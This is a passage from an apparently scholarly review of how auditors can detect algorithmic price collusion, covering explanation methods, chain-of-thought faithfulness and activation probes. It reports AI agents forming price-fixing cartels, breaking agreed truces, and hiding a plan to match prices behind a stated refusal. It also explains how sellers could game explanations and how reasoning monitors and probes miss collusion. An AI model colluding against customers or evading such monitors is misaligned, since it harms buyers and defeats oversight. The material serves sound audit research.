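| Shapley value if all comparison prices are 1.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value if half are 1.92 and half are 1.47 | 0.225 | 0.095 |

An auditor who used the gradient to measure sensitivity to a rival's price, and treated that sensitivity as a sign of collusion, would clear the threatening seller and flag the competitive one. A small change in the rival's price doesn't affect the threatening seller's price, since 1.91 is still above 1.70, while the competitive seller's price follows every change smoothly.

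The Shapley value reveals the threat only if the comparison data contain low prices. A successful threat keeps low prices out of the market, and therefore out of the seller's records. If 1% of the comparison prices were below 1.70, the value would be 0.0045, less than half a cent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice as calculating SHAP values for the situations that arise while the software runs, which would miss the threat in a stable cartel.

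An auditor can add low prices to the comparison data, but then the competitive seller also has a positive value. The threatening seller's larger value reflects a larger price drop, but it doesn't show whether the drop is punishment.

Attributions can also mislead when inputs are related. If the network also receives the seller's own sales, it may learn to detect a rival's price cut from a fall in sales, and the attribution to the rival's price could then be close to zero. Even an accurate attribution of zero would not clear the seller, because Courthoud found that sellers can keep prices high without observing their rivals' prices.

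*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argues that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete, and that analysts should also explain an agent's performance. For a seller, this would mean asking how much each input contributes to its long-run profit. That is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it may not reveal the threat either, because as long as the rival keeps charging 1.92, the threatening seller would earn just as much without seeing the rival's price.

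### Counterfactuals and simplified copies

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output in a specified way. For example, an auditor might ask what rival price would have made the seller charge at least 0.10 less. The answer is any price below 1.70 for the threatening seller, which reveals the trigger that the gradient didn't show, and about 1.67 for the competitive seller. These answers are so close that the trigger alone doesn't distinguish the two sellers either.

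They differ in how far they undercut the rival. If the rival charges 1.69, the most profitable reply for that period is about 1.57, which earns 0.317. The threatening seller charges 1.47 and earns 0.306, giving up 3% of its profit to hurt the rival. Dorner distinguished this costly punishment from ordinary competition. To find it, the auditor has to combine the counterfactual with estimates of costs and demand.

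Counterfactuals can also describe situations that couldn't happen. A real price cut by a rival would change the seller's sales and stock as well, so an auditor who changes only the rival's price may be testing the network on a situation unlike any in its training.

Policy distillation replaces the network with a simpler copy, often a decision tree, which reaches a price through a series of yes-or-no questions. The auditor records the network's prices in many situations, fits a tree to them, and checks how often the tree gives the same price as the network in new situations. A tree with one question, "was the rival's last price at least 1.70?", reproduces the threatening seller's prices exactly.

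But the agreement rate can be misleading. If 99% of the test situations have high prices, a tree that always charges 1.92 agrees with the network 99% of the time and leaves out the threat. The auditor should therefore measure agreement separately for situations that follow a price cut.

A small decision tree can also make competitive pricing look like a threat to punish a rival's low prices. If rival prices are spread evenly between 1.47 and 1.92, the one-split tree that best approximates the competitive seller gives a price of about 1.62 when the rival's price was at least 1.70 and about 1.52 otherwise. The seller's price changes smoothly with the rival's, so the jump at 1.70 comes from the tree.

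### No validation for detecting collusion

No published study appears to have tested whether feature attribution, counterfactuals or distilled trees can distinguish colluding sellers from competing ones. The closest applications explain prices or bids for other purposes.

*The Bidding Games* (2025) applies SHAP to a program that learned to bid in auctions on the Polygon blockchain. Over 1,000 test auctions, its bids depended on many inputs, including how much recent winners had paid, and no single input dominated. This suggests that the program adapts to market conditions, but it doesn't show whether the program is competing, since a colluding bidder could also base its bids on what recent winners paid.

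ASSUME's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Tutorial* applies SHAP to a simulated power plant that learns how to bid. The plant is five times the normal size, so its bids noticeably affect market prices. High bids in this example could come from the plant's own market power, which an auditor would need to rule out before suspecting collusion.

*Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization* (Biggs, Sun and Ettl, 2020) distils a complex model into a decision tree that sets personalised prices, so that a seller can check the tree for fairness and still earn high revenue. *Investigating, Predicting, and Mitigating Collusive Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Pricing AIs* (Schlechtinger, 2024), a doctoral thesis, finds that machine learning can accurately predict when sellers' prices will become collusive. These predictions don't explain why prices become collusive, and the thesis lists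 explainable models as future work.

A proper validation of an explanation method would start with sellers whose strategies are already known. Researchers could train some networks to copy the punishment rules that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote by hand, and others to copy competitive sellers that react to their rivals. The method would be useful to an auditor if it could separate the two groups without labels. The test should include competitive sellers that react strongly, because punishing sellers are too easy to tell apart from sellers that ignore their rivals.

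### How a seller could manipulate an explanation

A seller under investigation has a reason to make its software look harmless, and it may be able to do so without changing its prices. If the seller supplies the comparison data, it can reduce the threatening policy's Shapley value from 0.225 to zero by leaving out the low prices.

Gradients are just as easy to alter. Suppose the seller adds this term to its price, where *p* is the rival's last price:

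0.001 × sin(360 × (p − 1.92))

The term never changes the price by more than a tenth of a cent, so the threat to charge 1.47 remains. But at a rival price of 1.92, it raises the gradient from 0 to 0.36, the same as the competitive seller's.

Software could also detect an auditor's test inputs and respond with competitive prices, because explanation methods often combine inputs in ways that never occur in the market, such as a rival's price cut to 1.47 with sales that show no sign of the cut. Testing only situations from the seller's records would avoid this, but in a stable cartel those records contain no price cuts. A better test is to simulate a complete price cut, including its effects on sales and stock, on a sealed copy of the software that actually sets the prices.

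A seller could instead use a decision tree from the start, so that the policy is its own explanation. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, train trees directly and find that the results are competitive with those of trees trained to copy a network. A regulator that required such trees would not have to check whether a separate explanation was faithful to the policy.

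It would still have to work out what the policies do together. The threatening seller is already a decision tree with a single question. Two copies of it that start at 1.92 stay there, but if one cuts its price to 1.66 for one period, they take turns charging 1.92 and 1.47 from then on.

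## Reading the stated reasoning of language-model sellers

A language-model seller's chain of thought gives an auditor an explanation in plain English. It might reveal a plan to keep prices high, but it might also give a reason that had no effect on the price.

Asking a model whether it would collude isn't enough to find out. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked GPT-4 whether using it to help set their prices would lead them to collude with other sellers. It answered no, but GPT-4 agents in their experiments kept prices well above the competitive level. Merchants could rely on such an answer in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

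### High prices from ordinary instructions

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the standard test market for 300 periods. They gave each agent its unit cost and a price above which no customer would pay, but didn't explain how demand worked. Every period, each agent received up to 100 periods of market history and two notes it had written the period before, one for plans and one for insights. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them that their rival was a program.

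Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had the market to itself. It needed its notes to do this reliably, succeeding in all 12 runs of a follow-up test with them but in only six without them.

They compared two prompts that both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore many pricing strategies. The first, the profit prompt, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

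Over the last 50 periods, agents with the undercutting prompt charged 1.689 on average, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. Agents with the profit prompt charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their combined profits came close to the monopoly level. When the two sellers used different prompts, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more.

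Agents with the profit prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a price lower than a competitor's would typically sell more, so the undercutting prompt didn't work by giving the agents new information. Its wording seems to have changed what they took into account.

Fish and colleagues told agents with a version of the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always better than later profit. This should have lowered prices by making the threat of a future price war less of a deterrent, but the average price, 1.685, barely changed. The agents' plans were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

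In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and the collusion index was 0.70 by price but only 0.43 by profit. Two sellers that both held steady at 1.79 would have scored 0.89 by profit. Some of these agents must therefore have charged quite different prices from their rivals or overshot the monopoly price, so the average price overstates how well they coordinated.

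### Searching the plans for price wars

To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues first searched the plans from the 42 main runs for the phrases "price war" and "pricing war", and found 239 sentences. They used a model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings, to check whether each was closer to statements such as "avoid a price war" or to ones such as "start a price war". They found that 221 were closer to avoiding one, and about 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

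The agents that charged more also wrote more about avoiding price wars, but this doesn't show that concern about price wars raised their prices. The prompt could have affected the price and the wording separately, or an agent could have chosen a high price for some other reason and then written a plausible justification.

### Inserting text into the plans

Fish and colleagues tested the effect of the text by changing it. They could do this because a simulation, unlike a human seller, can go back to an earlier moment and run again with one thing altered. The test works like this:

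1. Return a completed run to the start of a period between the 2nd and the 13th.
2. Replace one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erase its insights in case they contradict the new plan.
3. Let the agent set a price.
4. Compare it with the price the agent set at that point in the original run.

They did this with three sentences in each of the 42 runs, for both agents and all 12 periods, which gave 3,024 comparisons. The inserted sentences raised prices by 0.039 on average. The prompt and market history were the same in both versions, so neither could explain the difference.

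However, the test changed two things at once, because the agent also lost its insights. In a second experiment that helps separate the two effects, Fish and colleagues inserted four sentences about undercutting at the same points in the same runs, and prices fell by 0.038. Both experiments erased the insights, so that can't explain why one set of sentences raised prices and the other lowered them. The difference between the two price changes, 0.077, is the better estimate of how much the content mattered, and equals about 17% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

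This is good evidence that what an agent writes in its plans can affect its next price, but weaker evidence that fear of price wars explains the high prices in the original runs. The 42 runs produced about 25,200 sets of plans, so fewer than 1% of them could have contained one of the 239 sentences. The test also measured only the next price, early in each run, when the agents were still exploring.

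Fish and colleagues have an answer to the first problem. The price-war sentences raised prices by 0.058 under the undercutting prompt but by only 0.020 under the profit prompt. They infer that the profit prompt already made agents try to avoid price wars, even when their plans didn't mention one. But prices under the profit prompt may also have had less room to rise because they were already high. If Fish and colleagues are right, an auditor can't rely on searching the plans, because they usually didn't mention price wars even when the agents were trying to avoid them.

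### How the agents reacted to each other

The second analysis used only prices. Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period:

price now = constant + γ × own last price + λ × rival's last price

γ measures how much a seller sticks to its own price, and λ measures how much it follows its rival. With the profit prompt, γ was 0.484 and λ was 0.103. With the undercutting prompt, γ was 0.280 and λ was 0.022, which was only marginally significant.

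Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, because sellers charged less after a rival's cut and more after a rise, and the effect faded over several periods. But ordinary competition produces the same pattern, and these reactions were weak. If a rival cut its price by 10 cents, a seller with the profit prompt charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and eventually 2 cents less if the rival's price stayed down. A seller that maximised only its current profit in this market would respond to the same cut by charging about 4 cents less.

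Neither analysis forced one agent to cut its price to see how the other would respond, a test Calvano and colleagues ran on Q-learning sellers. Fish and colleagues' method of resetting runs would have made this test easy, and it would have given more direct evidence of punishment.

### A replication with lower prices

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but prices were lower overall. They exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and 29% with the undercutting prompt, and the average price with the undercutting prompt was below that level. The effect of wording therefore seems to generalize across models better than the finding that language-model sellers overcharge whatever the prompt.

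Garra's runs also reversed the original result on reactions. Sellers with the undercutting prompt followed their rivals more closely than those with the profit prompt. Their plans also contained 1,610 sentences about price wars, nearly seven times as many as in the original experiment, even though prices were lower. An auditor comparing different models shouldn't treat more talk of price wars as a sign of higher prices.

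Garra then tried three ways to bring prices down:

- **A warning.** The prompt told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices.
- **A hidden penalty.** The simulation reduced a seller's profit if prices stayed above the competitive level. The penalty grew with the size of the overcharge and how long it had lasted. The agents saw only their reduced profit.
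- **A third seller.** It set random prices close to the competitive price for two sellers.

The table gives the average collusion index by price, from seven runs with each prompt.

| Change to the market | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning helped, but prices in six of the seven profit-prompt runs remained above the competitive level. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, partly because another competitor lowers prices even when nobody is colluding. The index accounts for this by using a lower competitive price of 1.39, and the agents' prices fell below that too.

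The hidden penalty also shows that an auditor can't learn from agents' plans about a cause the agents don't know about. The penalty brought prices close to the competitive level, but Garra searched the plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that the agents had recognised it. An auditor who read only those plans wouldn't have learned why prices were low.

Garra reports that all three measures reduced talk of price wars. That comparison is probably misleading, because the count without any measure appears to cover 42 runs and each of the other counts only 14. The agents wrote about 38 sentences about price wars per run without any measure, 36 with the warning, 48 with the penalty and 11 with the third seller. Garra didn't repeat the text-insertion test because of its cost, so the causal result still comes from GPT-4 alone.

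### Comparing stated causes with inferred ones

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared the causes that nine language models gave for their prices with causes inferred from the prices themselves. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the behaviour. There is reason to doubt that chains of thought are faithful. Lee and Park cite earlier tests in which researchers slipped hints into questions, and reasoning models acknowledged using them less than 20% of the time.

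Each model played against copies of itself for 300 rounds, in markets with two or three sellers. Before setting a price, it saw last round's prices and its own total profit, and reasoned step by step. In the two-seller market, Lee and Park measured two kinds of faithfulness.

**Structural faithfulness** asks whether a seller names the right causes. Another language model reads each chain of thought and lists its causal claims, such as "my rival's price affects my price". Lee and Park keep any claim that appears in at least five of the 300 rounds. They then infer a second set of links from the data, using statistical tests of whether one quantity helps to predict another. The comparison covers four quantities: the seller's price, its rival's price, its sales and its profit. The score is

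(3*J* + 2*D* + 1) ÷ 6

where *J* is the number of links found in both sets divided by the number found in either, and *D* is the share of the common links that point the same way. Suppose a seller states three links and the data also yield three. Two are the same, but one of those points the opposite way. Then *J* = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, *D* = 0.5 and the score is 0.58. Two sets with nothing in common score 0.17. Lee and Park describe a further adjustment that would make the minimum zero, but most of their published scores match the formula without it.

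**Intent faithfulness** is how closely a seller's stated attitude matches its behaviour. Lee and Park use key words to label each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They label the price competitive if it is below the rival's last price, cooperative if above, and neutral if about equal. Then they compare how often each label occurs in the reasoning and in the prices. The resulting divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the reasoning and prices have no label in common, so a low figure means high faithfulness.

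### Results for the nine models

Lee and Park measure collusion by profit, but their benchmarks for two sellers are wrong. They calculated the competitive and monopoly profits as if μ were 1, although the market used 0.25. They got 0.183 and 0.316 instead of 0.223 and 0.338. As a result, some of their scores exceed 1, which should be impossible, and two sellers charging the competitive price would score 0.30 instead of zero. The table therefore includes scores recalculated with the correct profits. The three-seller benchmarks are close to correct.

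| Model | Collusion index, two sellers (published) | Collusion index, two sellers (corrected) | Collusion index, three sellers | Structural faithfulness | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
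| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.69 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −1.29 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | −1.38 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −1.66 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.90 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most, but its structural faithfulness was below the median. GPT-5 had the highest structural faithfulness and also earned more than the competitive profit. Lee and Park conclude that collusion and faithfulness are separate, and that reading chains of thought can't be the only safeguard against collusion.

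The correction leaves the ranking unchanged but weakens another of their findings, that collusion fell for all three proprietary models when a third seller joined. With the correct benchmarks, collusion fell substantially only for Sonnet 4.5, barely changed for GPT-5, and rose for Haiku 4.5.

The study also does not rule out a link between collusion and structural faithfulness. The rank correlation across the nine models was −0.30, but with so few models it would have to be about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant.

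### Granger causality as a standard of truth

The structural scores are only as reliable as the links that Lee and Park inferred from the data. Their main test is for Granger causality. One series Granger-causes a second if adding its past values to the second's own past values improves predictions of the second. For two sellers, they added another method that can also detect links within the same round.

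These tests work only when prices change. If two sellers hold their prices at 1.92 because each would respond to a cut with a price war, neither price can help predict the other. A seller that wrote "I'm keeping my price high because my rival would retaliate" would be giving the true reason, but the test would find no link to support it. Sellers' stated reasoning can therefore appear less faithful as their collusion becomes more stable.

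This probably affected the three-seller results, where Lee and Park checked whether each seller's reasoning mentioned each rival and whether those mentions matched the Granger links between their prices. In one example, the Sonnet 4.5 sellers reached nearly the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there, while the GPT-5 sellers went through a price war and recovered. Sonnet's low score and GPT-5's high one may reflect how much the prices moved more than how honestly the sellers explained them. The published scores are also hard to interpret. In one GPT-5 run, all six possible links appear in both the reasoning and the prices, which should give a score of 1, but the published score is 0.68.

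With two sellers, many of the links describe how the market works rather than the seller's motives. For example, a seller's price affects its sales, and its sales affect its profit. A model can therefore earn a good score by describing basic economics correctly without explaining why it chose its price.

The stated links also contain errors. They were extracted by Qwen-2.5 32B, which was also one of the nine sellers. Lee and Park checked its work on 40 chains of thought, half from GPT-5 and half from Qwen. It found 93% of the causal claims, and 87% of those it listed were correct. But 13 of its 18 false claims named the wrong cause, which is what structural faithfulness is meant to measure. None of the 40 chains came from Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, so the check doesn't show whether extraction errors partly caused its low score.

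The scores also depend on how often a seller has to make a claim before it counts. If a claim must appear in 20% of rounds instead of about 2%, GPT-5's score falls from 0.94 to 0.77, slightly below that of Qwen-2.5 14B.

### Whether a monitor could have caught the collusion

A monitor looking for collusion needs only some sign that the seller is trying to keep prices high, not a complete and accurate account of causes. Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, had one of the lowest intent divergences, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have identified coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone. They found no cooperative language from any of the six open-weight models, most of which priced below the competitive level. In this experiment, cooperative language looks like a useful warning sign.

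The intent measure can't prove this, though. Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price every round count as neutral, as do two that both charge the competitive price, because neither charges more than the other. A low divergence could mean only that a seller wrote neutral remarks about keeping its price steady and then did so. The measure also compares totals, so a seller could write cooperatively in half the rounds, price cooperatively in the other half, and still appear perfectly faithful.

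Lee and Park claim in their paper's subtitle that monitoring chains of thought "cannot detect" collusion, but they didn't test a monitor. Testing one would mean giving it the reasoning of sellers known to be colluding or competing and counting its misses and false alarms. The hardest cases would be colluding sellers that never write about cooperation and competing sellers that write about avoiding price wars. If colluding sellers often didn't mention cooperation, an auditor with access to the model could try activation probes, which look for signs of collusion in its internal states.

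### Sellers that differ from each other

Most of these experiments pair a model with a copy of itself, but real competitors may use different models, data and instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion persists despite such differences. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ran each combination 10 times. The first seller was always patient, meaning its prompt told it to value next period's profit at 95% of this period's.

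| Second seller | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| The same patient model | 22% |
| A smaller model, also patient | 21% |
| A model told to care only about current profit | 10% |
| A model that can't see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| A Q-learning seller with a frozen policy | 2% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ. An auditor who tests a model against identical copies of itself could therefore overestimate the prices it will charge in a real market.

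But most of these tests change more than whether the sellers differ. Two sellers that both cared only about current profit charged the competitive price, so a mixed pair at 10% is about halfway between the two matching pairs. Replacing one patient seller with an impatient one may have just replaced a seller willing to collude with one that wasn't. Similarly, the test of unequal data has no comparison in which neither seller can see its rival's prices. The pair with different model sizes is the clearest test of difference alone, since both sellers were patient and had the same data. Their prices hardly fell, although they took 458 periods to settle instead of 195.

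The stated reasoning of that pair suggests how they coordinated. In the first 344 rounds of one run, the larger model's reasoning mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times. The larger model also changed its price less often than the smaller one, which gradually began to follow it. Keppo and colleagues treat such text as suggestive and don't claim it explains how the models work.

Sellers also mentioned price wars where collusion was weaker. In a market with five sellers, one wrote that undercutting "could lead to a price war", even though prices never settled at a high level. A monitor that searched for the phrase would flag both markets.

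Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion fades as the number of sellers grows. However, they compare every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers join, to about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, and using those prices changes the result.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
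|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price. Five failed to settle on a stable price within 1,000 periods, but they were still charging well above the competitive level when the experiment ended. (The figure for five is the lowest price any of them charged in the last period, so the average was probably higher.)

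### Price-fixing in simulated businesses

The sellers in these experiments could communicate only through prices, but agents in a real business might also have email. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, studies this in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models each run a simulated vending machine at the same location and try to build up as much money as they can. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena.

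Later Claude models did so too. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model fixed prices less often than its predecessors, but that its reasoning showed awareness of the price fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

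Knowing the law doesn't seem to have prevented collusion. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed price floors and ways to divide up products. A monitor reassured by the first remark would have missed the later proposals.

Promises to cooperate were unreliable as well. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed and could email each other under pseudonyms. Drinks cost them $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs.

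These emails provide different evidence from a chain of thought. A proposal to set a minimum price and a rival's acceptance could show the agreement that American cartel law generally requires, whether or not the sellers kept to it. Private reasoning matters more when the messages look innocent. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, a news summary of the Andon Labs report, describes a case in which Fable 5 refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An auditor who read only the emails would have seen a refusal. The private plan would have shown an intention to match prices, but not an agreement to do so.

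## Probing the internal activations of language models

If a language-model seller's reasoning gives no sign of collusion, an auditor can try an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers. The main evidence on whether probes can detect collusion comes from simulated committees and code reviews, not from pricing. Later tests suggest that the probes, which looked almost perfect in early results, mostly detected an instruction to collude.

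### How a probe scores agents

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or part of a word, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen3-32B, one of the models in these studies, each list has 5,120 numbers. Researchers train a probe as follows:

1. Run some agents that collude and some that don't.
2. Record each agent's activations at the end of its messages, in a few middle layers.
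3. Rescale each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Use logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the two groups.

To score a new message, the probe multiplies each rescaled activation, *z*, by its weight, *w*, and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀z₅₁₂₀

A higher score means that the activations look more like a colluder's.

Collusion takes at least two agents, so the auditor also needs a score for the group. Suppose four agents score 2.9, 2.5, 0.3 and −0.1. The simplest group score is the highest of these, 2.9. Another is the average of the top two minus the average of the bottom two, 2.7 − 0.1 = 2.6, which suits groups with exactly two colluders. If the auditor doesn't know how many agents are colluding, a scan can compare every possible set of suspects:

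(average inside the set − average outside) ÷ √(1/number inside + 1/number outside)

The top two agents get 2.6 ÷ √(½ + ½) = 2.6. The top agent alone gets 2.0 ÷ √(1 + ⅓) ≈ 1.73, and so do the top three together. The scan therefore picks out the top two.

### Two measures of accuracy

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

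An auditor also has to choose a score above which to investigate. To measure recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, the auditor sets this threshold so that, say, 1% of honest cases exceed it, then calculates the share of colluding cases that do. A probe can have a good AUROC and still miss most collusion at a threshold this strict.

### Near-perfect results on NARCBench

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of tests for detecting collusion from activations. In the main test, a committee of four agents chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver transplant. Each of the 50 scenarios is run twice. In one run, all four agents are honest. In the other, two of them receive a secret instruction to push the worse option and can plan together in private.

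Rose and colleagues kept the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders had clearly coordinated and voted as instructed. They tested each subject area, such as medicine or finance, with a probe trained on the others. The best method reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all four models. Probes trained only on committees also reached 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game in which two players secretly shared information about the cards.

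These figures use the best of five methods for scoring a group, and the best method changed from test to test. For one model playing blackjack, the five methods' results ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, so an auditor who had to choose a method in advance could have done worse than guessing.

Results were also weaker on six other tasks, including code review and stock recommendations. The best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure is imprecise because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would have raised the false-alarm rate to nearly 3%.

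A more basic problem is that only the colluders had been instructed to collude, so the main probe may be detecting the instruction rather than a decision to follow it. Rose and colleagues varied the names and wording, and gave all four agents an identical final request. They also trained a control probe on two random halves of the honest agents, and it found no difference. But neither half had received the instruction, so this control can't show which of the two the main probe detects.

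### Agents that refused to collude

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added the missing comparison by giving some agents the same instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to go along with it. Nearly all of these agents then declined in their private messages. The study reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, and added a second task in which a board decides whether to accept a flawed code change.

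Mohsin and Rahman found that a probe trained by the NARCBench method didn't distinguish colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing. They also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe by including refusers among the honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00 and caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. They took these scores before the committee voted, because after the vote a rule that only checks the votes can reach 0.990 on successful collusion.

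The better probe could still have been relying on the prompt, since only the refusers' prompts contained the extra sentence. To check, Mohsin and Rahman passed the same public messages through the model again, without the instruction or the private messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in the code-review task and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction explains most but not all of the result. Some of the fall may also have occurred because the probe was trained only on messages with their instructions.

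Another result suggests that the probe responds to the instruction to collude. It raised an alarm in 59% of the runs in which the colluders made no private deal and didn't vote for the option they were supposed to push.

### What probes can detect besides the instruction

To find out whether activations also contain an agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents the collusion instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. Some did and others refused. A probe trained to separate the two groups can't succeed by detecting the instruction, because every agent received it.

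| AUROC for separating | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers, instruction present | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders from refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join from those that chose to refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The probe's score of 0.73 suggests that activations carry some information about the decision. But once the instruction is removed, colluders and refusers differ only in what they wrote, so the probe may be detecting the decision from the message.

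An AUROC of 0.73 is weak for monitoring, because a randomly chosen refuser outscores a randomly chosen colluder 27% of the time. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of refusers catches only about 7% of colluders. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sellers are colluding and the probe performs equally well on these sellers. At that threshold, the auditor would flag three or four colluding sellers and about ten honest ones.

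With the instruction present, the best version of this probe caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. More training data is unlikely to fix the low recall, because training a simpler version on 674 joiners instead of 160 raised recall only from 10% to 14%. The worst false alarms came from agents that had coordinated in private for honest reasons.

Probes did much better when the goal was trained into the model's weights. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies, without the colluders' instruction, and another on the replies of honest agents that had coordinated. Given the same honest prompt, the first copy voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time and the second never did. A probe trained only on instructed agents separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, so it must detect something besides the text of an instruction.

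However, the old alarm threshold no longer worked, because it flagged 21% of runs with the honest copy and 28% with the original model, as well as every run with the colluding copy. The probe could also be responding to traces of the colluders' writing style that fine-tuning left in the weights.

Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as mostly detecting an active collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused, wherever the goal came from, and to a lesser extent the agent's decision to act on it.

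### Why tacit collusion may be harder to detect

Tacit collusion between sellers involves no instruction to collude. Two pairs of sellers can receive the same request to maximise profit, and one pair may compete while the other keeps prices high. A probe that mainly detects instructions would detect little in either pair. This conclusion is an inference from other tasks, but tests on uninstructed collusion support it.

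In one such test, Rose and colleagues had pairs of agents check each other's work. A software fault kept the agents from sending each other enough information for a proper check, but they sometimes approved the work anyway. Probes trained on the committees scored between 0.49 and 0.73, depending on the method, and three of the five methods did no better than guessing. The agents stated reasoning about collusion in only two of the 229 rounds labelled collusive, so it isn't clear whether they were colluding or just showing poor judgment.

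Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, on another team's recordings of uninstructed collusion. A classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because the agents in the recordings discussed their collusion openly.

The result for goals trained into a model's weights gives some reason to think that a probe might detect a lasting aim of avoiding price wars, if a model acquired one while training in a market. But competing and colluding sellers both aim to maximise profit, so their goals differ much less than those of honest committee members and saboteurs.

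An auditor who can record a model's activations can usually demand its prompt too, and reading the prompt would be a simpler way to check whether the seller had secretly told the model to collude. A probe could still be useful if the auditor couldn't see the prompt.

### The closest pricing study

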